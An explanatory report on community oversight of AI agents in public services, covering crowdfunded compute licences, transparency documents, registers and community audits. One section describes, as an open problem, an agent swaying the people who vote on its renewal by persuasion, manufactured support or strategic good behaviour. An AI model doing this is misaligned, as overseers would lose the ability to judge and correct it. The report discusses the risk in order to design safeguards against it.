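The paper is entirely theoretical, and Chandra and colleagues have not tested the rule with real people or a working agent. They prove that, under their assumptions, people do best by contributing only to the side they prefer. For supporters, this holds only if the agent is worth at least as much to them as their contribution and possible bonus combined. Otherwise they might gain more from its failure. Chandra and colleagues also prove that people gain nothing by waiting to contribute, as long as others do not react to the timing.

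Their main theorem is that the agent runs exactly when the scores would meet the floor and the margin if everyone contributed as much as they were willing to. It assumes that everyone knows how much the agent matters to everyone else, and that no group could do better by acting together. These are demanding assumptions for claimants who have never met. The theorem also assumes that people are willing to contribute up to full value, an assumption taken from research on crowdfunding.

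The proof also seems to conflict with the payment rules. It assumes that a losing objection costs nothing because the contribution is refunded, but under the rules the objector loses the contribution if the agent runs. Objectors who expected to lose would then be better off keeping their currency, which would make opposition look weaker than it was.

The two opposing markets come from *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs* (2019), which models public projects that some people oppose. It also models people who disagree about whether a project will succeed, but leaves combining the two cases to future work. Chandra and colleagues combine them by assuming that rewards for accurate forecasts do not affect what people contribute. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but someone who forecasts that the agent will fail may well also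 pay to stop it.

### Which agents it could govern

Chandra and colleagues restrict the rule to agents with a definable community and reversible effects. The agent must also be able to do more when given more computing, people must disagree about it, and someone must be able to establish what it did. They exclude catastrophic risks, weapons and general-purpose consumer chatbots. An agent that distributes electricity in a city is a strong candidate, because people can check whether the power stayed on.

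They rate public services such as benefits only as a medium fit. The office could pay a wrongly refused claim later, but that may be too late for a family that has already lost its home. Cutting the agent's computing budget would not make it more accurate either, since it could handle half as many claims and still get the same share wrong. The hospital's triage chatbot is a worse fit because its errors could cause deaths, which cannot be undone.

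The advantage of a compute licence over a promise to stop is that the chip enforces the decision without the deployer's cooperation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that a software update could add basic licensing to some existing chips within a year. Someone with physical access to the chips could still defeat it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger design, in which a separate processor controls the AI chip inside a sealed case and erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with the case.

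According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), manufacturers would probably build licensing into new chips only if the law required it. American law does not require this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act would help officials locate chips but not switch them off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). One of its sponsors, Bill Foster, has promised a separate bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

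Whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the final say. If the benefits office held it, managers could renew the agent's licence even after losing the vote. Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among community representatives or giving it to a regulator or an independent agency. A city could get some of this protection without special chips by having an independent body control the office's account with the company that hosts the agent.

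### An agent that influences its own voters

Unlike a publicly funded bridge or park, an AI agent may be able to influence the people who decide whether it keeps running. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. An agent might persuade people directly, create an appearance of public support, or behave especially well because its record affects the next vote. It could do any of these without intending to influence the decision. If the benefits agent learned to be reassuring, claimants might support it even while it missed payments they were owed.

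Chandra and colleagues define a robust rule as one that gives the same decision even if the agent has shifted people's views by up to a certain amount, but they do not have such a rule. As partial safeguards, they separate the agent's daily operation from its governance, review a halt before making it final, and base compensation on verified outcomes instead of opinion. The renewal decision still depends on what people contribute, so an agent that changed their minds could still win renewal. Giving voters independently checked error rates before each renewal would help, provided the agent did not write the summary of those rates.

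## Documents that let a community check a system

A steering body needs to know more than a system's error rates before it votes. The nine claimants who oversee the benefits office's chatbot also need to know what the system is for, which people the testers included, what failed, what has changed since the last vote, and who made the decisions. Developers and deployers already write several kinds of document that answer some of these questions.

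### Five questions and the documents that answer them

| Document | Question it helps to answer | What it contains | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register entry, from the deployer | What is the system for? | Its purpose, the department in charge and the role of staff | Known risks, outside checks and how to appeal |
| Model specification, from the developer | What is the system for? | Rules for how the model should behave | How often the model follows them |
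| Datasheet, from whoever collected the data | Whom does the data cover? | Where the data came from, how people collected it and who agreed to its use | For the largest models, most of these details |
| Model card, from the developer | Whom did the testers include? | Intended uses and test results, preferably for each group | Results for local groups and tasks |
| System card, from the developer | What failed before release? | Faults and dangers that testers found, and the safeguards against them | Details that outsiders would need to repeat the tests |
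| Incident log, from the deployer or an outside body | What failed in use? | Harms and faults, with dates and repairs | Faults that nobody reported |
| Impact assessment, from the deployer | Who decided, and why? | Expected harms, safeguards and the names of those who approved them | Error rates, and objections that managers overruled |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled the datasheet on the sheets that come with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, in which developers would report results separately for different groups. But a developer's card for a general-purpose model might include a Somali score on a broad language test but not cover housing benefit. The office therefore has to write its own card for the finished chatbot, with an error rate for each language. Members also need the office's written instructions to the model, since a rule about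 immigration status would appear there and not in the developer's specification.

A system card covers a model and its safeguards, and can run to more than a hundred pages, but that length does not guarantee that outsiders can check it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that developers publish many test results but seldom enough detail for anyone else to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers.

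Public incident logs give a rough picture of AI failures in general. The AI Incident Database listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). A monitor run by the OECD counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026. The two evidently count different things, and either total could rise because more people use AI or journalists write about it more.

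The benefits office needs its own log, which should include the number of conversations as well as complaints. Twelve complaints from 400 conversations in Somali would be a rate of 3 per cent, while 12 from 12,000 in English would be 0.1 per cent.

Members cannot rely on any of these documents to learn what changed. A developer might write "improved accuracy in several languages" in its version notes, but a claimant who had complained could not tell from this whether anyone had fixed her problem, or whether a later update had brought it back.

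### A complaint in the participation ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, February 2026) proposes the Participation Ledger, a machine-readable database that would link each complaint to the change it caused. An outsider could use it to follow a complaint through successive versions of a system. The ledger would also record a community's right to pause the system and any payment due to the people who contributed.

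In the paper's invented example, residents at a planning workshop use an image generator to picture a waterfront promenade and notice that the images lack continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. A facilitator acting as a steward, someone authorised to act for the community, records the complaint as a "contribution". The entry includes the prompt that produced the images, the residents' reasons, and the terms on which others may reuse the material. A sample entry elsewhere in the paper lists the contributor's role and pseudonym, a fee of 50 Canadian dollars, consent for research and design, and a three-year limit on keeping the record.

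The system's maintainers then rewrite a shared prompt and add a filter that requires visible ramps and continuous paths. They record this as a "change" linked to the complaint and attach a test, made up of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants wrote. Version 1 passes, so the organisation turns on image generation for its consultations.

Version 2 fails the same test. The steward issues a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until the maintainers make another repair and the test passes again. The people who contributed the test then receive a "participation credit" because their test caught the fault. The organisation sets the monetary value of a credit in its own policy or contract.

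The most useful part of the design is that the test can be reused after the workshop ends. The benefits office could rerun claimants' test conversations about immigration status on every version of the chatbot, so claimants would not have to notice the problem again.

The ledger also makes it harder to change old entries unnoticed. Each entry carries a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and can include the hash of the previous entry. If a manager later softened the wording of an old complaint, the entry's hash would no longer match the copy in the next entry. This protects only what someone has entered, and maintainers could record a change but omit the complaint that prompted it. Mushkani therefore suggests letting stewards co-sign changes or block a release that lacks the required links.

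A voucher works only within what the paper calls the "adoption boundary", the part of the operation that the adopting organisation controls. The benefits office could pause its own chatbot but could not make the developer withdraw the model from other customers. If managers ignored the voucher, the only result would be evidence of this in the ledger, unless a contract or internal rule obliged them to comply.

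If people are paid for tests, they might submit dozens of trivial ones to collect credits. A cap would limit this, as would paying only for tests that stay in use over several releases. The records could also expose claimants who criticise an office they depend on. Mushkani recommends using pseudonyms and storing sensitive text outside the ledger, with only its hash inside, but accepts that a permanent record can still conflict with a person's right to withdraw.

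The ledger suits complaints that maintainers can turn into a test. If Somali speakers object to the office using a chatbot for benefits at all, no set of prompts can test whether the office has addressed their objection. The office could record their reasons as a contribution, and an auditor could see that no change followed, but someone would still have to decide whether the objection was right.

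The case for the ledger comes from the documents of four urban AI projects. Three did not specify what participants were paid, if anything, though they may have paid people without saying so in public. None fully documented which contributions led to which changes. Mushkani co-wrote papers on three of the four projects and so knows much of this work well. Nobody has run the ledger on a working public service. So far Mushkani has checked only that sample entries fit the proposed format.

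### How much AI developers disclose

A steering body can only work with the documents it receives, and the largest developers share little about how they build their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the mix of languages in their training data or keep a public log of changes. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, two researchers separately scored each of 13 companies and initially agreed on 89.4 per cent of the scores.

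Companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

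Companies disclosed least about the early stages of development. On average they scored 27 per cent of the available points for data, labour, computing and other inputs, 46 per cent for the model itself and 49 per cent for its use and effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs. A steering body that wanted to know why a chatbot was bad at Somali would therefore have trouble finding out how much Somali was in the training data.

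The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two editions are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent. Still, some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

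A high score shows that a company is open, not that its model is safe or fair. A company can even earn some points by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. The scores also describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

Customers may have some influence over what companies disclose. On average, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points for inputs as the others. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy, in which case a city could do the same, but four companies are too few to establish this.

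Cost is unlikely to explain all of the secrecy. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five of these summaries in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, and the best came from Apertus, a Swiss open-source project with far less money than the leading companies. In March 2026 they found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Those companies may have more to lose from disclosure, since details of their data could help competitors or help copyright holders sue them.

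### What government registers leave out

Registers are the most developed attempt to tell the public about AI in government. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records from 17 registers and inventories covering 72 countries. They sorted each register's questions into 23 common fields. Most registers had fields for a basic description of a system, but few had fields for appeals, risks, the legal basis or outside evaluation, which a steering body most needs to know about.

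Das and Guha distinguish between information that is missing because a register has no field for it and information that is missing because an agency left the field blank. Redesigning the form fixes the first problem, but the second requires someone to follow up with the agency. Adding fields does not necessarily produce more information, as the registers with the most fields often had many blanks. Two inventories of the same country often listed different systems, so a member who cannot find a system in a register cannot conclude that the government does not use it.

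The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since December 2022, but Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites these figures and suggests adding a link to a model card or datasheet to the register forms. Neither the Dutch standard nor one that several European cities share has a place for such a link. Most readers could then stop at the short entry, while a steering body's analyst could go on to the technical documents.

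Cities may also register only the systems that are unlikely to draw objections. Cath and Jansen found that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. A narrow register can grow, however, since Amsterdam's Smart Check later appeared in the Dutch register.

### Mapping a welfare tool from its register entry

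*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) tested how much outsiders could learn from a single entry. The entry was for Avola, software that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules taken from the law and does not learn from data, so it should be easier to explain than a chatbot.

Six of the study's eight participants worked on maps of the system in two three-hour workshops. Two were from the city, two from civil society organisations and two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The researchers gave them a draft map, drawn mainly from the register entry, and asked them to mark what was missing or unclear.

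Each group noticed different gaps. City staff added the politicians who commission and approve the software. Staff from civil society organisations added complaint routes missing from the entry, including the courts and the data protection authority, and asked whether the city's risk assessments applied to the current version. The ombudsman's staff added the least, because they cared more about how a decision affects a person than about how the system works. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

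The entry stated that the city had carried out two impact assessments, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights, but gave no findings from either. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment from the city and found no evidence in it of rights violations. But when asked how it measured errors, the city had written that the errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

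de Troya and colleagues used the maps to work out how a wrongful refusal could happen and go uncorrected. A caseworker might accept a recommendation based on outdated records because the software seems only to apply the law. The claimant complains, and staff handle her case separately from similar ones. Since nobody counts the errors, nobody asks the supplier for a repair. If she goes to the ombudsman, the assessment says that experts performed "legal tests" but does not describe them, so the ombudsman cannot check them either.

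This chain of events is hypothetical, and the study did not find a claimant who had lost benefits through it. The study covers one tool in one city, and none of the participants took part as a benefit claimant. But it shows that a register entry can have every box about safeguards filled in and still leave experienced readers unable to judge whether the safeguards work. The study also supports writing registers partly for ombudsmen, journalists and campaigners, who have the time and skill to use them on other people's behalf. A steering body with its own analyst could also use registers this way, and its members could supply the claimants' experience that the study lacked.

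### Documents without power

Even an excellent document changes little if its readers cannot act on it. Oakland's residents learned from a police report how many number plates the city's cameras had recorded, but the cameras kept running. Cath and Jansen say registers may be a form of "ethics theater", because a city can cite its register as proof of oversight that nobody carries out. Filling in forms may also take staff time away from fixing the system.

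Nieuwenhuizen reports that having to fill in a register entry prompted Dutch civil servants to consider whether a system was justified, what law allowed it and how they would manage its risks. This may improve some systems even if the public never reads the entry. Peljto and colleagues conclude from the wider research that registers have worked better as internal checks than as a way for outsiders to hold governments to account.

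Requiring complete documents before a launch would not be enough. The entry for Avola would have passed a check for blank fields, since it had a "yes" for both questions about impact assessments. The rules should ask for answers that members can test, such as the error rate in each language, the number of people in the sample and the name of the person who accepted the result. The office could save staff time by requiring the full set only for systems that might seriously harm someone.

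### What to keep secret, and from whom

Keeping some information secret protects the same people that disclosure is meant to protect. If only four Somali speakers in a district used the chatbot in March and one lost her flat, a public table of incidents by language and district could identify her to her neighbours. Publishing the exact wording that makes the chatbot reveal claimants' records would help criminals until the office fixes the fault. Developers also have a fair claim to keep their training methods from competitors, though competitors could learn very little about those methods from the chatbot's error rate on housing questions.

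Tiered access deals with most of these cases by giving different readers different versions. The public might see the chatbot's purpose, its yearly error rates for each language and how to appeal. Members of the steering body could see monthly results and incident reports with names removed. Their analyst and an independent auditor could see the raw conversations and the developer's confidential material. Reports of security faults could become public after the repair or after a fixed period, such as the 90 days security researchers often give a company before they publish a flaw.

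Whoever assigns documents to tiers may put anything embarrassing in the most restricted one. The European Union's planned database of high-risk AI will have a non-public section for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay. There may be good reasons to hide how some of these systems work, but they are weaker reasons for hiding that a system exists. A steering body's rules could make publication the default, require a written reason and an end date for each exception, and let someone independent of the office settle disputes.

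A public document also has to make sense to the public. Rotterdam's auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. The benefits office could draft a one-page version in English and Somali with a few claimants, then test whether other claimants can use it to find out if they can refuse the chatbot, who checks its advice and how to challenge a mistake. If several of them can't find these answers, the page needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

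Simple wording can also mislead. "A caseworker makes the final decision" is easy to understand, and the register contains a similar statement about Avola. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that such a statement leaves out the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Readers would learn more if the page also showed how long a caseworker has for each claim and how often caseworkers overrule the software.

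## Independent audits with community members

The benefits office counts its chatbot's errors itself and decides how to describe them. In an independent audit, people the office does not control examine the system against stated criteria, which gives claimants a way to check the office's account. A community auditor is a member of an affected community who helps set the audit's scope, carry it out or judge its findings.

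Auditing an algorithm usually means giving it many inputs and studying the results, since outsiders rarely see the code. Specialists who do this alone can miss serious faults that ordinary users soon notice. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that specialists may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm or may not anticipate the situation in which it arises.

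An audit has seven steps, and community members can contribute to all of them.

| Step | What a community auditor can add | What takes specialist skill |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Experience of what goes wrong, and doubts about whether the system should exist | Turning a worry into something testable |
| Setting criteria | A view of what counts as a failure | Choosing a measure and a fair comparison |
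| Gaining access | Their own conversations and records | Negotiating for logs and documents, and protecting personal data |
| Collecting evidence | Realistic requests in their own words and language | Sampling, and repeating tests under the same conditions |
| Judging severity | Knowledge of what a mistake costs | Estimating how often it happens, and why |
| Reporting | A check that the report says what they meant | Recording enough detail for others to repeat the tests |
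| Checking the repair | Trying the repaired system in ordinary use | Rerunning the original tests and looking for new faults |

### From a complaint to a test

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, lists four ingredients of a successful audit: a system that affects the public, a suspected problem, a baseline for comparison and a measure. A complaint that the benefits chatbot is "bad in Somali" has only the first two. An auditor could add the baseline and the measure by asking the same 200 housing questions in Somali and English and comparing the shares of wrong answers.

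The choice of baseline can decide the result. An error rate of 18 per cent in Somali looks terrible compared with 3 per cent in English, but might look tolerable compared with the mistakes caseworkers make without an interpreter. Claimants and managers will probably prefer different baselines, so they should agree on one or both before testing starts.

They should also choose the measure in advance. The review warns that auditors "can almost always find some metric that suggests inequity". If an auditor tried 20 unrelated measures on a perfectly fair system, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A manager could likewise search for the measure on which the chatbot looks best.

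Community members may also question decisions made before the system produced any output. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at a European AI conference, where 16 queer participants split into four groups and each group examined one scenario. The scenarios were a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells advertising based on users' disclosures, a filter for sexually explicit images, and the work of labelling hateful content. Each group had 30 minutes to sort possible harms with a worksheet and trace them to a stage of development.

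All four groups traced harms to how the problem was defined and how the data was collected. Participants who examined the image filter asked who had defined "sexually explicit", and by whose norms. Those who examined the mental health chatbot worried that transcripts of past therapy would teach it to treat queer identities as an illness. They also pointed out that a flawed chatbot might still be worth having for someone in a hostile home with no sympathetic therapist nearby, a judgement that would be hard to reach from test results alone.

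The groups discussed types of systems and did not test actual products, so the workshop covered the early steps of an audit but not collecting evidence. All the participants had technical backgrounds in AI or worked on AI policy. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that the shared worksheet may have led the groups towards similar conclusions.

Teachers in Hawai'i went further in setting their own criteria. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one example, ChatGPT described Captain Cook's welcome in Hawai'i, the growing tensions and his "tragic" death, but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. This answer would fail an audit that checked whose history it told, though it might pass one that checked only for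 false statements.

The teachers wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. They cared about a source's genealogy, the line of people through whom the knowledge had come, because it is central to Hawaiian practice. An ordinary citation would not include this genealogy. The workshops produced designs for tools, so they show what these teachers would look for but not how much they would find.

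### Access and evidence

Anyone can test a public chatbot by talking to it, but outsiders who find a fault cannot see how often other people encounter it, or whether it comes from the office's instructions or the developer's model. To answer those questions, auditors need logs and documents from the organisations they are auditing.

Communities can gather some of the evidence themselves. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for reporting conversations with ChatGPT. A user states the purpose of the conversation, describes how it went, rates it from 1 to 5 and pastes a link to the full text. In a two-week trial, 26 American college students sent 206 reports, of which the researchers could analyse 194.

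The students gave an average rating of 4.19, yet about 23 per cent of the conversations failed to do what the student wanted. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for single exchanges. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, while noting that about a tenth of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. A company that looked only at ratings and conversation length could have counted this as a success. The benefits office could make the same mistake if it relied on a satisfaction survey.

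The students chose which conversations to report, so the failure rate does not apply to their use of ChatGPT in general. It also excludes mistakes they never noticed. That could be a serious omission in a benefits audit, because claimants may not know what they are entitled to. An adviser would have to check a sample of the conversations that claimants thought had gone well. The researchers set the questions and classified the failures in this trial, but another community could change the form to ask its own questions.

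Volunteers cannot read every answer a large system produces. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem in *End-User Audits* with IndieLabel, a tool they used to audit software that scores online comments for toxicity. A participant labels a few comments. The tool compares these labels with those of people who labelled the software's training data, and predicts how the participant would label all the other comments. It then points the participant to topics where their labels and the software's scores are likely to differ.

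Seventeen people without technical backgrounds tried the tool. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, along with some that had received little attention. For example, the audited software failed to flag veiled forms of hate, and it flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. The tool's predictions saved a great deal of labour, but they may be least reliable for the communities that most need an audit, because the tool has little to base its predictions on if few people with a participant's outlook labelled the training data. Auditors should therefore check a sample by hand before they report a total.

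AI can also suggest tests. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for faults in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The agents proposed attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With their help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

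However, the suggestions could narrow what people tried next, and participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes. A community audit run this way could present one model's assessment of another as the community's opinion. Auditors of the benefits chatbot could use agents to draft test questions but record their own verdict on each answer before seeing an agent's.

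### Judging severity

Claimants know the consequences of missing a rent payment, but it is less clear how well lay people can judge the severity of faults across a whole system. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people online to assess descriptions of 13 government systems, ranging from housing allocation to immigration fraud detection. Each person saw up to three. The researchers had scored the severity of each system themselves, for comparison.

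Participants' risk ratings rose only slightly with the researchers' severity scores. Each extra point of severity added 0.14 points to the average rating, so on five-point scales the least and most severe systems would differ by little more than half a point. About four in five participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average participants named only about half the groups on the researchers' list. They were good at noticing risks related to race and national origin, but mentioned parents in only 29 per cent of the cases where the researchers expected it.

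A panel can make up for much of this. If each auditor has a 29 per cent chance of thinking of parents, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of five will (1 − 0.71⁵). This assumes that they think independently, which is less likely once a confident member has spoken, so each auditor should write a list before the group meets.

The study may also underrate the participants. When they named a group that was not on the researchers' list, such as veterans, the researchers counted it as a false positive, although their list may have been incomplete. On the other hand, participants first saw a worked example by a fictional social worker, which may have prompted them to look for inequality. They also had no personal stake in the systems, so the results apply more to lay people in general than to affected communities.

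### Reports and repairs

Readers of an audit need to know who carried it out. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that reports describe the auditors' expertise, experience, credentials and social position, because these affect what they are likely to notice. A report on the benefits chatbot might say that the auditors were a statistician, a welfare adviser and six claimants, two of whom speak Somali, but it need not name the claimants.

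Engineers need different information. Park and colleagues interviewed four responsible AI practitioners and found that they needed more than a summary of failures. They wanted to know what the auditors had covered and how they had produced each finding, and to repeat a successful attack after a repair. A report that the chatbot "was confusing about immigration" would be of little use to them without the whole conversation, the language, the date and the version of the model.

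Auditors also need to test a repair more than once, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in 30 per cent of conversations, a single retest has a 70 per cent chance of missing it even if the developer has repaired nothing. The chance that ten retests all miss it is about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰). Auditors should also reword some of the questions, because the developer may have fixed only the answers to the exact questions in the report.

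Park and colleagues based part of their design on WeAudit, a platform for examining image generators. Its users explore a system, inspect and reflect on what they find, report it, and then discuss and verify one another's reports. According to Park and colleagues, users found subtle failures in a field study lasting several weeks, and practitioners were interested in using the reports in their regular evaluations. This interest is encouraging, but companies are still free not to act on the reports.

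*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that audits started by users have led major technology companies to change or abandon algorithms. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. The company's own tests confirmed a bias, and in 2021 it changed how it displayed photographs. Those users had publicity, which a few Somali-speaking claimants might not get. A steering body could make up for this by requiring the office to repair the fault or pause that part of the service within 30 days of any serious finding, and by requiring that the original auditors do the retest.

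### Do community auditors find what specialists miss?

*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues from case studies that ordinary users can detect harms that are hard to find with existing kinds of audit, because users encounter a system in real situations and as social norms change. This is plausible, but case studies of successful discoveries cannot show how often users look and find nothing, or what specialists would have found with the same effort.

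A direct test would have a community team and a technical team audit the same system separately. None of the experiments above did this. Pranav and colleagues state that, without such a comparison, they cannot show that their method finds harms technical audits miss. Lam and colleagues come closer, since their participants reproduced some findings of formal audits and added others. But those formal audits had their own aims and methods, and specialists using IndieLabel might have found the same things. Jackson and colleagues compared lay people's ratings with their own, but neither group audited a working system.

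A city could run the missing experiment before launching a chatbot. A team of specialists and a team of claimants would test it with the same budget and number of hours. A third group would then remove duplicates and judge the severity of each fault without knowing who had found it. If the specialists found 20 faults and the claimants found 15, with five in common, the claimants would have found ten that the specialists missed. The severity scores would show how serious those ten were.

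The overlap would also help estimate how many faults both teams had missed. The claimants found five of the specialists' 20 faults, or a quarter. If the 15 faults they found in all were also a quarter of the total, there would be 60 faults. The two teams together found 30, so they would have missed another 30. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the same obvious faults, the true total will be higher than 60.

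The city can include claimants before it has such evidence, because they are also entitled to help decide what counts as a failure. But the existing studies do not justify replacing the technical audit with a community one.

### Who controls the auditor

An auditor's independence depends on who pays them, who appoints them, who grants them access and who controls publication. An audit can be independent in only some of these respects. The table compares New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software, the student trial of MonitrLLM and a possible audit of the benefits chatbot.

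| Audit | Who pays | Who appoints | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring software | Usually the employer or the software's supplier | Usually the employer or the supplier | The employer or the supplier | The employer, which must post a summary |
| Student trial by Ojewale and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers | The students, through ChatGPT's sharing links | The researchers |
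| Benefits chatbot | The city, from a budget the office does not control | The steering body | The office and the developer, under terms agreed before launch | The auditor, after the office has had two weeks to correct factual errors |

The student trial relied on a feature that OpenAI could withdraw, so its independence from the company was limited. Auditors also need to be independent of the community, because a steering body that already wanted to ban the chatbot might appoint an auditor who agreed with it. Agreeing on the criteria in advance and publishing anonymous test data would let others check the result.

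New York City's Local Law 144 shows how an audit requirement can achieve very little. Since July 2023, the city has required a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to select job candidates. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's supplier, but the employer or supplier can choose and pay the auditor.

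The law uses a narrow measure. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Auditors must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool, subject to other laws on discrimination.

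Employers also have discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that its recruiters still make the decisions. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. Outsiders could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it did not cover them.

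The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, probably because few rejected candidates know that software was used.

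*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, draws on ten interviews and a survey of 152 people involved in AI auditing. It recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, notice to the people a system assesses, disclosure of the main findings, reporting of actual harms and some form of accreditation for auditors. It also recommends that the people most likely to be harmed take part directly. New York's law provides for notice and a published summary, but it gives candidates no say in what the auditors examine. Disabled candidates might have asked whether a timed video interview put them at a disadvantage, which ratios for sex and race cannot show.

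Californian legislators have tried to regulate AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, the bill AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report their misconduct. That right to complain is useful, but it would not give the public a role in the audits. Another bill, SB 813, originally proposed that the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models. Certification would give developers some protection from lawsuits. Calling the organisations "multistakeholder" would not guarantee patients or claimants a seat on them. If developers could choose between several organisations, they would also have a reason to pick the most lenient.

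In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to this and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could have much better access than any of the community auditors in these studies. But access alone does not determine who appoints the evaluators, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, or whether affected people can put questions to them.

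Later that month, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It therefore could not give affected people an enforceable right, even if its text mentioned them.

### The burden on community auditors

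Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen people at an AI conference cannot speak for all queer people. How much this matters depends on what the auditors claim. One Somali-speaking claimant can prove that the chatbot mistranslates the word for rent arrears, but showing how often it does so, or whether most Somali speakers would prefer a flawed chatbot to none, requires evidence from many other people.

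Jackson and colleagues suggest that public oversight should focus more on helping people deliberate and less on demographic representation, because the backgrounds of participants in their study had no significant effect on the risks they perceived. This conclusion is too broad for a real audit, because the participants read short English descriptions of systems that did not affect them. Deliberation among people who speak only English will not reveal a bad translation into Somali.

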